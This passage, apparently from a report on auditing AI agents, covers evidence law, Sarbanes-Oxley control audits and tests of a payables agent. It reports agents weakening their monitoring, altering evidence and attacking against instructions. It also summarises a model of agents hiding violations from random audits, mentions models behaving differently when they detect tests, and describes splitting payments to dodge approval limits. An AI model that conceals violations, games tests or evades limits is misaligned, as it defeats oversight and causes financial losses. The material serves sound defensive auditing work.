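An agent that can edit the log files or use the signing key is in the same position as the administrator on day 15. An agent told to free disk space might delete old logs without intending to deceive anyone. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

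The log therefore belongs on a separate machine, under an account that lets the agent's software add entries but not change or delete them. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the machine that runs the agent holds neither the keys nor the policies. The staff who operate the agent should not administer the log either. The agent's machine needs to send each entry as it occurs, because once an attacker controls that machine, its new entries are untrustworthy and separate storage can protect only those that arrived earlier.

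Economists have a further reason to secure the evidence before spending more on audits. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and decides how much effort to spend on hiding the violation. The provider audits at random and sets the penalty. In simplified form, audits deter the agent if, for every way of hiding that is open to it,

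p × d × S ≥ g − c

where p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit finds the violation despite the concealment, S is the penalty, g is the gain from the violation and c is the cost of hiding it.

If a violation gains the agent 10 and the penalty is 1,000, auditing 1% of runs is enough, provided the agent hides nothing and an audit always finds the violation. If the agent can reduce an audit's chance of finding the violation to one in ten by giving up 4, the company has to audit 6% of runs. A penalty ten times larger would reduce that to 0.6%. But if giving up 4 lets the agent destroy the evidence completely, audits never find the violation, and the agent gains 6 even when the company audits every run, however large the penalty. The company then has to make the evidence harder to destroy or the violation less rewarding, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping when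 it cannot finish a task properly.

Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent in the model, but only if the evidence survives, the agent cannot learn in advance which runs will be audited, and the provider can make the penalty large enough. When audits become more frequent, agents that still break the rules put more effort into hiding it, so the share of them that get caught can fall. A company that finds fewer violations after doubling its audits cannot tell from the count alone whether its agents are behaving better.

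Gans and Holden apply the model to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but durable evidence did not prevent the violation when the other two conditions failed. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away no more than the credit for the task, and most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had also fixed the grading method in advance, which made the method worth learning about.

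Gans and Holden assume that the agent understands the audit rules and responds to them in its own interest. They also assume that whoever sets the penalty can build it into the agent's training objective, which a model provider can do but the payables company cannot. They concede that a penalty on paper may not change what an agent prefers. For a company that only deploys agents, the useful part of the result is d, because the company can decide where to keep the log and who can edit it.

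### Getting the log into court

A US federal court can admit a log that has no hash chain. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a record to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. For a machine-generated record, the party can do this under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. An engineer who knows how the payables log works could usually give this evidence. The anchored hash is most useful after the log is admitted, when the other side can still argue that someone might have altered it and the jury decides how much to believe.

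Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since December 2017, allow a qualified person to certify electronic evidence in writing instead of appearing as a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which the certifier normally identifies by hash. If the copy's hash matches the original file's, the copy is exact. The other side must receive notice and a fair opportunity to challenge the certificate.

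A matching hash under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) shows that a copy is identical to the original log, but it can't show whether the log was edited before it was copied. The company therefore also needs a hash that it sent to an outside party on the day the log was recorded. For the vendor's trace, the company needs a certificate from someone who understands the vendor's system.

An authenticated log can still be excluded as hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records if someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time of the event and the company made and kept such records as a regular practice. The exception fails if the other side shows that the source or the circumstances are untrustworthy. Routine logs fit these conditions much better than a reconstruction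 written after a lawyer's letter arrives.

Much of an agent log may need no hearsay exception, because the federal rules define hearsay as a statement by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically were not hearsay. The court treated the machine's accuracy as an authentication issue. On that reasoning, timestamps and tool calls are not hearsay either, but a supervisor's typed approval is a person's statement and may need the business-records exception. The company can offer the fraudster's email without an exception, because it is only proving that the agent received it.

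The reply from the vendor's agent that the bank details were correct is harder to classify. No person made the statement, and authenticating it proves only that the agent sent it. Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin finds a gap in the rules for such statements, according to an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). Experts have to show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, but no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

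Proposed Rule 707 was meant to fill that gap. Under the text that Law360 quotes, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards for expert testimony if those standards would apply to a witness who gave the same evidence. The output of "basic scientific instruments" would be exempt. A plain list of tool calls would probably fall outside the rule because it contains no expert opinion. An AI system's analysis of millions of log entries, offered to prove that an agent caused a loss, could well fall within it.

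Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the comment period ended in February 2026. In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance it. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for that autumn, and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project. For now,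 a party that wants to keep out an agent's unsupported conclusion has to rely on general rules such as Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence that is far more likely to mislead a jury than to help it.

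## How Sarbanes-Oxley audits internal controls

A reliable log can show that nobody called the supplier before the payables company sent $48,000 to a fraudster, but not whether staff normally made such calls or whether anyone independent had ever checked. For listed US companies, the rules on that kind of checking come mostly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

### Enron, WorldCom and the Act

Enron, an energy trader, hid debts in partnerships it kept out of its accounts. WorldCom, a telephone company, recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which turned losses into reported profits. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 and WorldCom in July 2002. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law nine days later. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, failures like these harmed thousands of shareholders and employees.

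The same accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had audited both companies, and its shredding of Enron papers helped prompt a separate part of the Act that makes destroying documents a crime. *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (Coates, 2025) describes a decade of worsening audits during which the profession largely regulated itself. The U.S. Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and writes the standards they follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, oversees the PCAOB. Coates, a Harvard law professor, is not a neutral witness, because he has advised the PCAOB and was once the SEC's general counsel.

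The Act doesn't tell companies which controls to have. Coates calls it a disclosure law, under which even a large company may leave a weakness unfixed to save money as long as it tells investors. But, as he also notes, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act requires public companies to have controls, and disclosing a weakness does not remove that duty.

### What the officers sign

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification with each quarterly or annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for internal controls and give their conclusions from a recent evaluation of those controls.

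The officers also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, about any serious control deficiency. They must also have disclosed any fraud, however small, that involves management or employees with a significant role in the controls. The fraud disclosure would not cover the $48,000 fraud if no such person took part, but the officers might still have to disclose the control failure that allowed it.

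Section 906 requires a second statement from the same two officers and carries criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who signs knowing that the report breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years if the officer signs "willfully". The statement doesn't mention internal controls. It seems to cover them only indirectly, because the officers certify that the report meets the securities laws' reporting requirements, which for an annual report include an assessment of controls.

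Since so much depends on what the officers knew, many companies have managers lower down sign similar statements to them first.

### Management's assessment and the COSO framework

Section 404(a) requires each annual report to state that management is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting, and to include management's assessment of whether those controls were effective at the end of the financial year. Management cannot call the controls effective if it knows of any material weakness, the most serious grade of deficiency. It also cannot base its assessment on the auditor's tests.

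SEC rules require management to judge effectiveness against a recognised framework that its publisher developed with public comment. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control, the auditor uses the same framework as management. Most US companies choose the one from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a group of five accounting and finance associations. COSO published it in 1992 and revised it in 2013. It divides internal control into five components, which in a payables department might look like this:

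- **Control environment:** the finance director supports a clerk who holds up an urgent payment to check it.
- **Risk assessment:** someone has considered that a fraudster might try to change a supplier's bank details.
- **Control activities:** the clerk telephones the supplier before making the change.
- **Information and communication:** the clerk has the supplier's real number and knows whom to tell if something is wrong.
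- **Monitoring:** internal auditors check from time to time that the calls take place.

A company meets the COSO standard only if all five components exist, work in practice and work together. The framework explains them through 17 principles but does not list required controls, so two companies with quite different procedures can both pass. Management, and then the auditor, must therefore judge whether the controls are "effective".

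### Choosing which controls to test

Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to report on management's assessment. In practice, the auditor gives a separate opinion on the controls. The same firm audits the accounts and the controls in one engagement, and it dates both reports the same day.

The PCAOB tells auditors to start with the published accounts and work down to individual controls. At the payables company, the auditor would first ask which figures could be wrong by enough to matter to investors. Suppose the company earns $40 million a year before tax and the auditor treats an error of $2 million, or 5 percent of that profit, as material. Five percent is a common starting point, although the standard sets no figure.

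The amount owed to suppliers is large and changes with thousands of transactions, so it is a significant account. The auditor then considers what the published figure implies, including that the debts are real, that none is missing and that the amounts are right. The $48,000 payment to the fraudster made the figure incomplete, because the company's books showed the supplier's invoice as settled when the company still owed the money. Until somebody noticed, the accounts understated debt and overstated profit by $48,000.

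To find where such errors could arise, the auditor usually performs a walkthrough, following one invoice from its arrival to the ledger. The auditor uses the same documents and systems as the staff and asks them what they do at each step and how they handle other kinds of transactions. Staff often describe exceptions that the written procedure leaves out.

The auditor then selects controls that together cover the risk, and may ignore duplicates. Suppose the company also compares its books with suppliers' statements every month. The supplier's statement would list the $48,000 invoice as unpaid, while the company's ledger would list it as paid. If this comparison is precise enough to catch any material error in time, the auditor may not need to test the telephone calls. However, the auditor must examine some controls in every audit, including the process for closing the books and the conduct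 of senior management.

### Testing design and operation

To test a control's design, an auditor checks whether it would work if competent people followed it. Suppose the company's rule told clerks to call the number in the email requesting the change. The fraudster would answer, so the rule would fail the design test even if clerks always followed it.

To test operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether people with the right authority and competence actually carried out the control. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence. For the telephone calls, these are, from weakest to strongest, asking clerks whether they make the calls, watching a clerk make one, reading the notes of past calls, and calling suppliers to repeat the check. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. The one exception is that, if the auditor has already tested the control earlier in the year and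 the risk is low, questions alone may sometimes cover the remaining months.

The standard sets no sample sizes. Audit firms typically examine a few dozen instances of a control that staff perform many times a day. They gather more evidence if the control is complex or guards against a larger loss. One skipped call does not necessarily make the control ineffective. But error-free accounts do not prove that it works, because a company with no telephone rule can go years without a fraud attempt.

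Auditors also have to vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. They may use the work of the company's internal auditors, but they must rely on it less as the risk rises, and they may not use work by anyone who has little independence from the activity being tested.

If an outside vendor's service forms part of the company's information system for financial reporting, as a check of suppliers' bank details might, the auditor has to consider the vendor's controls too. The vendor can hire its own auditor to test those controls and can give customers the resulting report. A report that covers only the design of the controls provides no evidence that they operated. If the tests ended in September and the customer's year ends in December, the customer's auditor has to ask what has changed since. If the report states that the vendor's controls work only when customers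 take certain steps, the auditor has to check that the company took them. When no adequate report exists, the auditor can test the company's own checks on the vendor's output or go to the vendor and test its controls there.

### Automated controls and general IT controls

Many controls in a payables department run inside ordinary software. In a three-way match, for example, the accounting system compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and blocks payment if they differ by more than a set limit, say 2%. The auditor can submit one invoice that matches and another that is 5% too high. If the system pays the first and blocks the second, submitting 40 more of the same kind adds very little. A clerk may perform a check one day and forget it another, but the program will treat similar invoices the same way as long as its settings don't change.

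This reasoning fails if somebody changes the program after the test. Auditors therefore also examine the general IT controls that automated controls depend on, which cover program changes, access and computer operations. At the payables company, these might require a second person to test and approve any change to the accounting software, restrict who can alter the 2% limit, and alert staff when an overnight process stops halfway.

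The PCAOB lets the auditor rely on the previous year's test of the three-way match if the general IT controls continue to work and the auditor confirms that the match has not changed since that test. Auditors call this benchmarking. It suits stable, purchased software best, especially if the vendor does not let customers alter the source code. A reliable report of each program's last compilation date can serve as evidence that the programs have not changed.

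An automated control can stop working even if its code hasn't changed, because it also depends on its data and settings. An employee could raise the limit from 2% to 50% without touching the program. Changes in the business can also make a control ineffective. In the standard's example, a control that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts stops working when someone starts posting credits. The auditor therefore has to test the control again eventually, and the standard leaves the interval to the auditor's judgement.

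### Grading deficiencies

A deficiency exists when a control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time during their normal work. Its severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be. The auditor does not have to show that an error has occurred. A $48,000 loss is far below the $2 million threshold, but the same gap might have let through a hundred payments of that size, totaling $4.8 million.

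A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will not be caught in time. This is a fairly low bar, because the term comes from an accounting rule under which an event is reasonably possible if its chance is more than remote. The auditor does not have to express that chance as a percentage. A significant deficiency is less severe but still important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the accounts.

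The table uses invented faults at the payables company, all still present at year-end.

| Grade | Fault | Reason for the grade | Whom the auditor must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The telephone rule leaves out very small suppliers, whose invoices total $150,000 a year | Even if every payment went astray, the error would be far below $2 million | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Staff stopped making the calls in October, leaving $30 million of payments exposed, but the monthly comparison with suppliers' statements still works | The comparison would catch a loss well before it reached $2 million, but a key control has lapsed for three months | Management and the audit committee |
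| Material weakness | Staff stopped making the calls in October, and nobody makes the monthly comparison | Losses above $2 million could easily go unnoticed | Management, the audit committee and, through the published opinion, investors |

The last two rows differ because of the monthly comparison. Auditors call this comparison a compensating control, and it counts only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Several smaller faults that affect the same account can also add up to a material weakness.

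Each of these is in itself a warning sign of a material weakness: fraud of any amount by senior management, a correction of a material error in published accounts, a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and poor oversight by the audit committee.

Auditors do not have to look for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, and they are not allowed to issue a report saying they found none. An outsider therefore cannot take a favourable opinion to mean that the auditor found no deficiencies.

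### The opinion at year-end

If a material weakness exists at year-end, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion, meaning the controls were not effective. If the company restricts the auditor's work, or its managers refuse to confirm their responsibilities and disclosures in writing, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

An auditor can give an adverse opinion on a company's controls and a clean opinion on its accounts. An auditor who does not trust the controls can check the figures more directly, for example by writing to suppliers to ask what the company owes them. The accounts may turn out to be right even though the company had no dependable way of ensuring it.

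The opinion on controls refers to one day. Suppose the fraudster's email arrived in March, the company repaired its controls in June, and the auditor tested the new calls from July to December. The auditor can give a clean opinion as of 31 December without testing the old procedure. The audit of the accounts covers the whole year, so the auditor may still have to test the old procedure before relying on it for that audit. In the dispute with the supplier, the company could not fairly offer the clean opinion as proof that its controls worked in March.

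### Inspecting the auditors

Companies pay their own auditors, so the Act adds a check on the audit firms. By default, the PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects other firms that audit listed companies at least once every three years. Coates told Congress that PCAOB staff inspected more than 230 firms and reviewed more than 900 audits in 2024. The Act also limits the accounting profession's influence over the PCAOB's board. Exactly two of the five board members must be current or former certified public accountants, and no member may share in an accounting firm's profits.

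PCAOB inspectors examine parts of selected audits, relying heavily on the working papers that the law requires audit firms to keep. They cannot repeat a whole audit. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the client, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm addresses them within a year.

Audit firms must therefore maintain their own internal controls. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reports that the SEC has given final approval to a new quality control standard for these firms. The standard and small amendments to AS 2201 take effect on 15 December 2026.

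### Companies exempt from the auditor's report

Section 404(a) requires every company that files annual reports under the US securities laws to assess its own controls, but many of these companies do not need an auditor's report under Section 404(b). Whether a company needs one depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets the thresholds below.

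| Type of company | Public float | Annual revenue | Auditor's report on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Under $75 million | Any | Exempt |
| Small, with low revenue | $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | Exempt |
| Medium-sized | $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million or more | Required |
| Large | $700 million or more | Any | Required |
| Recently listed ("emerging growth") | Under $700 million once it has reported for a year | Under $1.235 billion | Exempt for about five years at most |

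The low-revenue exemption dates from 2020. According to GAO, the SEC had in mind businesses such as biotechnology firms, which can be very valuable for years before they sell anything. A recently listed company also loses its exemption early if it issues more than $1 billion of ordinary debt within three years. A small fall in share price doesn't free a medium-sized company from the requirement, because its float has to drop below $60 million before it becomes exempt on that ground.

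The SEC estimates that 51.9% of reporting companies already fall in the first two rows of the table or are otherwise too new or small for the requirement (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). That share would rise if the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal, which would raise the large-company threshold to $2 billion and exempt all other companies (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026).

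These rules generally don't apply to private companies, although some pay for an equivalent audit to reassure lenders. The vendor that checked the bank details may well be private.

### The regime's limits

Even a well-run audit offers only reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Controls depend on people, who make mistakes. Two people can also defeat a control by colluding, as when a clerk and a supervisor agree to approve a false supplier.

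Senior managers can override controls that bind everyone else, and those best placed to do so are often the ones who sign the certificates. At WorldCom, executives told accounting staff to make the false entries. Requiring a manager's approval does not prevent false entries that the manager ordered. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider this risk and whether the company's controls address it. Controls that reduce this risk might include checks on late or unusual entries in the books, on dealings with managers' relatives or other companies the managers control, and on estimates that managers could skew to improve the results.

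The audit also covers only financial reporting. If an agent emails one customer's medical history to another, no control over financial reporting has failed, unless the incident creates a material liability and the company fails to account for it properly. By contrast, for financial years starting in 2026 or later, the UK Corporate Governance Code requires directors to declare whether the company's material controls, including operational and compliance controls, were effective. However, companies can depart from the Code if they explain why, and it does not require an auditor to test the declaration.

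## Testing and attesting controls over AI agents

An auditor examining the payables company's agents must apply rules that regulators wrote for people and ordinary software. According to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, existing standards still largely govern AI in auditing, although the PCAOB asked for public comment in 2026 after a new chairman took over. The board received dozens of letters, and many of the writers wanted AI near the top of its agenda, Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports. Christina Ho, then a PCAOB member, had already said the board was behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

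One recent PCAOB rule that affects agents requires auditors who use electronic information a company received from outsiders to consider where it came from and whether anyone altered it afterwards. PCAOB staff (2025) have published examples of how to do this. The vendor's reply confirming the new bank details is such information, so the auditor can't accept the company's stored copy without question.

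COSO, whose framework most US companies use to judge their controls, published more detailed advice on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The advice, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), keeps the framework's five components and 17 principles and applies them to eight uses of AI, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It advises companies to treat whatever a model produces as a claim that needs evidence. The advice is voluntary, but a company that ignored it would likely have to explain why to its auditor.

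COSO also offers a working definition of when a company relies on AI for financial reporting. Suppose an AI system matches journal entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the result after reviewing only the system's output. COSO counts this as reliance, so the company should keep the prompt, settings and model version, justify its sampling, and retain enough evidence to show that the control worked. If a person repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items, COSO counts this as non-reliance and expects less evidence. That seems lenient when the person checks only a sample, because the AI alone still matches the remaining items.

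### The payables agent, control by control

The table applies the audit method to five controls at the payables company, with an invented approval limit of $10,000.

| Control | How it might work | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent has its own login, which can schedule payments but cannot add users or edit logs | Attempt a forbidden action under that login, and compare the year's permission changes with their approvals |
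| Approval limit | The accounting system holds larger payments until a supervisor releases them | Submit payments just below and just above $10,000, and several small ones that together exceed it |
| Separation of duties | The agent that changes a supplier's bank details cannot approve the change | Compare the two identities for every change in the log |
| Change control | A second person approves any change to the model, prompt or tools | Compare the settings in the logs with the approved versions |
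| Exception review | A clerk examines doubtful payments and a random sample of the others | Repeat some of the clerk's reviews, and plant known errors to see if the clerk finds them |

Existing permission controls can be applied to AI agents with little difficulty, because the accounting system enforces them whatever the model produces. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a much weaker control. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after researchers had told it not to. A few test payments will show whether the accounting system enforces the $10,000 limit, but if the limit exists only in the prompt, the auditor has to find out how often the agent obeys it.

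The limit also has to apply to the total of several payments. An agent that cannot pay $48,000 at once might make five payments of $9,600 instead. A clerk who did this would probably know it was wrong, but the agent may treat the limit as an obstacle to finishing the job. The accounting system should therefore add up recent payments to each supplier before it releases another.

Separation of duties is harder to reproduce. Companies divide work between clerks so that a dishonest one needs an accomplice. When a single agent changes the supplier's record, approves the change and schedules the payment, a fraudster has to deceive only that agent. Dividing the work between two agents may not help much. If each accepts 5% of fraudulent emails and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.25% of those emails (0.05 × 0.05). But if they run on the same model and read the same email, they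 could both accept the same 5%, and the second agent would add no protection.

COSO suggests comparing the answers of independent models. This should reduce the overlap in weaknesses, though models from different firms can still share some. Calling the supplier's old telephone number is a better second check because it adds evidence that did not come from the fraudster.

Companies also need to separate the people who configure an agent from those who approve its work. Anyone who can edit the prompt of an approving agent can, in effect, approve payments. COSO therefore treats prompts, thresholds and data connections as controlled settings, with a version history and a way to restore the previous version. For important processes, it recommends logging the model version, parameters, system messages and add-ons. An auditor can compare these logs with the list of approved changes.

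Exception review depends on the right cases reaching a person. In COSO's example, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue for human review. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person, and staff sample the results afterwards. The confidence score is the weak point because a model can be confident and wrong, and those entries never reach the queue. Staff therefore have to examine some entries that the agent was confident about.

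### How many tests are enough?

Most of the tests above examine the software around the agent. Testing is much harder when the control is the agent's own judgement, such as when the company expects it to notice a suspicious email about new bank details.

An auditor can test an ordinary automated control once for each kind of transaction, but a language model may answer the same email differently on two occasions. Even if the company turns off the model's deliberate randomness, small differences in the wording of real emails can change the answer. One correct answer therefore does not show that the agent will handle that kind of email reliably.

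The auditor can instead run many tests and estimate how often the agent fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, all n tests would pass less than 5 percent of the time.

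| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For larger samples with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. One failure in 25 tests raises the bound from 11.3% to about 17.6%.

The same arithmetic applies to clerks, and auditors have long accepted a few dozen tests of their work. Auditors also interview the clerks, look at other controls and check the accounts directly, so the sample is only part of their evidence. But a company may give an agent far more work than any clerk and supervise it less. If the payables agent handles 50,000 invoices a year, a failure rate of 11.3% would mean 5,650 mistakes, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean five.

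The number of tests needed depends on what the company is trying to prevent. Suppose it pays suppliers $120 million a year and the threshold for a material error is still $2 million. If mistakes fall evenly across payments and each puts the full payment at risk, the failure rate has to stay below about 1.7%. The auditor could support that with 179 clean tests. But a control can be good enough for the accounts and still fail several hundred times a year, and a supplier could lose $48,000 in one of those failures. The company may therefore want the 30,000 tests even if its financial auditor doesn't.

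The company can run 30,000 tests on a copy of the agent overnight, but writing that many realistic cases and deciding the right answer to each is harder. If only 600 suppliers change their bank details each year, collecting 30,000 real examples would take 50 years, so the company would have to invent most of the cases. Models can sometimes tell that a test is artificial, as the AISI replays showed, and may behave differently when they do.

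The formula also works only if the tests resemble the agent's real work, but a fraudster looks for cases the tests left out. If each differently worded email has an independent 1% chance of deceiving the agent, someone who sends 50 versions has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who finds wording that always works needs to send only one email. The company therefore also needs testers who try to deceive the agent. If they do not succeed, the formula cannot be used to calculate a failure rate from their attempts.

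COSO suggests that companies may have to redefine "control failure" for AI by setting acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other measures. This is sensible for day-to-day management, but COSO gives no figures for the ranges. A manager who can choose a range after seeing the results can make almost any agent pass, so the company should set the ranges in advance.

### When the provider changes the model

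Every test result applies to one version of the agent. If the provider replaces the model, the company cannot assume that 30,000 clean tests of the old model precisely predict how the new one will behave. The gap between Mythos 5 and its successor in AISI's tests shows how large a difference an update can make.

A company also cannot test and approve a change it doesn't know about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that AI developers often change their systems without giving outside evaluators early access, or announce the changes only after making them. An update may affect the model's training, the software around it, or the way the provider runs it to save money, without changing the model's public name.

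A company can ask its provider for a fixed version and a contractual promise of notice before any change, as COSO suggests. It should also be able to detect changes itself. Suppose the company runs the same 100 bank-detail cases every morning, and the agent has always passed them all. If an update raises the failure rate to 2% and the cases fail independently, the company has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure the next morning. Brundage and colleagues also mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's statistical "fingerprint". The company would still have to find out whether a change detected this way matters.

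The interval between checks also matters. In one of COSO's case examples, a vendor's update made a tool worse at reading scanned contracts. The legal team found the problem through quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours. But depending on when the update arrived, the tool could have been misreading contracts for almost three months. An agent that pays invoices could lose a lot of money in that time.

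The vendor's checking agent is harder still, because the payables company may not know which model the vendor uses. The payables company's contract would have to require the vendor to pass on notices from the model provider, or at least to repeat an agreed set of tests after each change.

### Checking every action instead of a sample

One response to the sampling problem is to test every change. If the log is complete, software can check all 600 of the year's bank-detail changes and report every one that lacks a matching approval from a permitted person. The auditor then knows how many changes broke that rule, with much less doubt than a sample of 25 would leave.

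A checking program works well for rules it can decide from recorded fields, such as approval limits and separation of duties. It is also an ordinary automated control, so the auditor can test it once for each rule and then rely on the controls over changes to it. If the program runs before a payment is sent, it can prevent a loss as well as report it.

Checking every change still leaves some doubt about future ones. Even if all 600 changes were properly handled, and next year's emails and agent are like this year's, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5%, which would allow three failures in the next 600 changes.

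The larger difficulty is testing the agent's judgement. The log can show that the vendor's agent replied "correct", but not that the new account belonged to the supplier. To check whether its agent judged 50,000 invoices correctly, the company needs the right answer for each, and if ordinary software could supply those answers, the company would have little need for the agent.

A second AI model can read every case and flag doubtful ones, but it will miss some and raise false alarms about others. If it wrongly flagged 1.2% of payments, the rate at which Aegis wrongly flagged harmless tool calls, staff would have about 600 false alarms a year to investigate. The company would also have to test the second model, using the same sampling arithmetic. COSO likewise says that monitoring systems need monitoring.

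It makes more sense to give the agent fewer decisions that nobody can check. For example, a fixed rule can require a telephone call to confirm every new bank account, however convincing the email requesting it. COSO advises companies to ask first whether generative AI is the right tool, because rule-based software is sometimes more reliable. An agent can still read the invoice and prepare the payment, while rule-based software controls whether the payment is sent.

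### Who can sign for an agent

An agent cannot sign a certificate, and no court can punish it for a false one. The chief executive and chief financial officer must still certify the controls, but they will rarely know much about the agent, so they need someone below them to take responsibility for it.

COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results. Before each quarterly report, the owner of the payables agent could give the officers a signed statement listing the model versions used, changes to permissions, known failures and any controls staff bypassed. This only works if the owner can suspend the agent without another department's permission, because a manager who can't do so is in a poor position to vouch for it.

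Internal auditors have the access they need to check the owner's statement throughout the year. They can rerun tests after an update and look at exceptions while people still remember them. But they work for the company, which limits how far outside auditors can rely on them. Neither they nor the owner can say much about the vendor's own controls.

### SOC reports on vendors

The usual auditor's report on a vendor's controls is a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. An independent accountant prepares it under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

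A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). Either report can be Type 1, which describes the controls and assesses their design on one date, or Type 2, which also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

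The payables company would want a SOC 1 Type 2 report on the vendor's checking service. The report should include a specific control, such as the agent comparing each new account with an independent source before confirming it. The accountant would still test only a sample, so the arithmetic above applies. If the control is described only as the agent "reviewing" the details, the company would learn very little from a clean report.

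The company also has to check what the report excludes. A vendor may exclude its own suppliers, including the firm that runs the model, and then the accountant has not tested how that firm handles updates. The model provider may have its own SOC 2 report. Brundage and colleagues note that some leading AI developers already hire conventional security auditors for this, but that outside assessment of AI-specific risks is much less developed. A provider with excellent control over passwords and servers can still supply a model that can be deceived by a fraudulent email.

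The attestation standards behind SOC reports are under revision. The proposal includes general updates and two new sections, both on sustainability information, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert February 2026* (2026). For now, the accountant and the vendor have to work out for themselves how to test an agent.

### AVERI's assurance levels

Some researchers want a separate profession to audit AI developers. One of the idea's main promoters is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched in January 2026. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wants to make such audits possible and run pilots, but does not intend to become the industry's auditor.

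Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through its interface, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
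| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Parts of the system's internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
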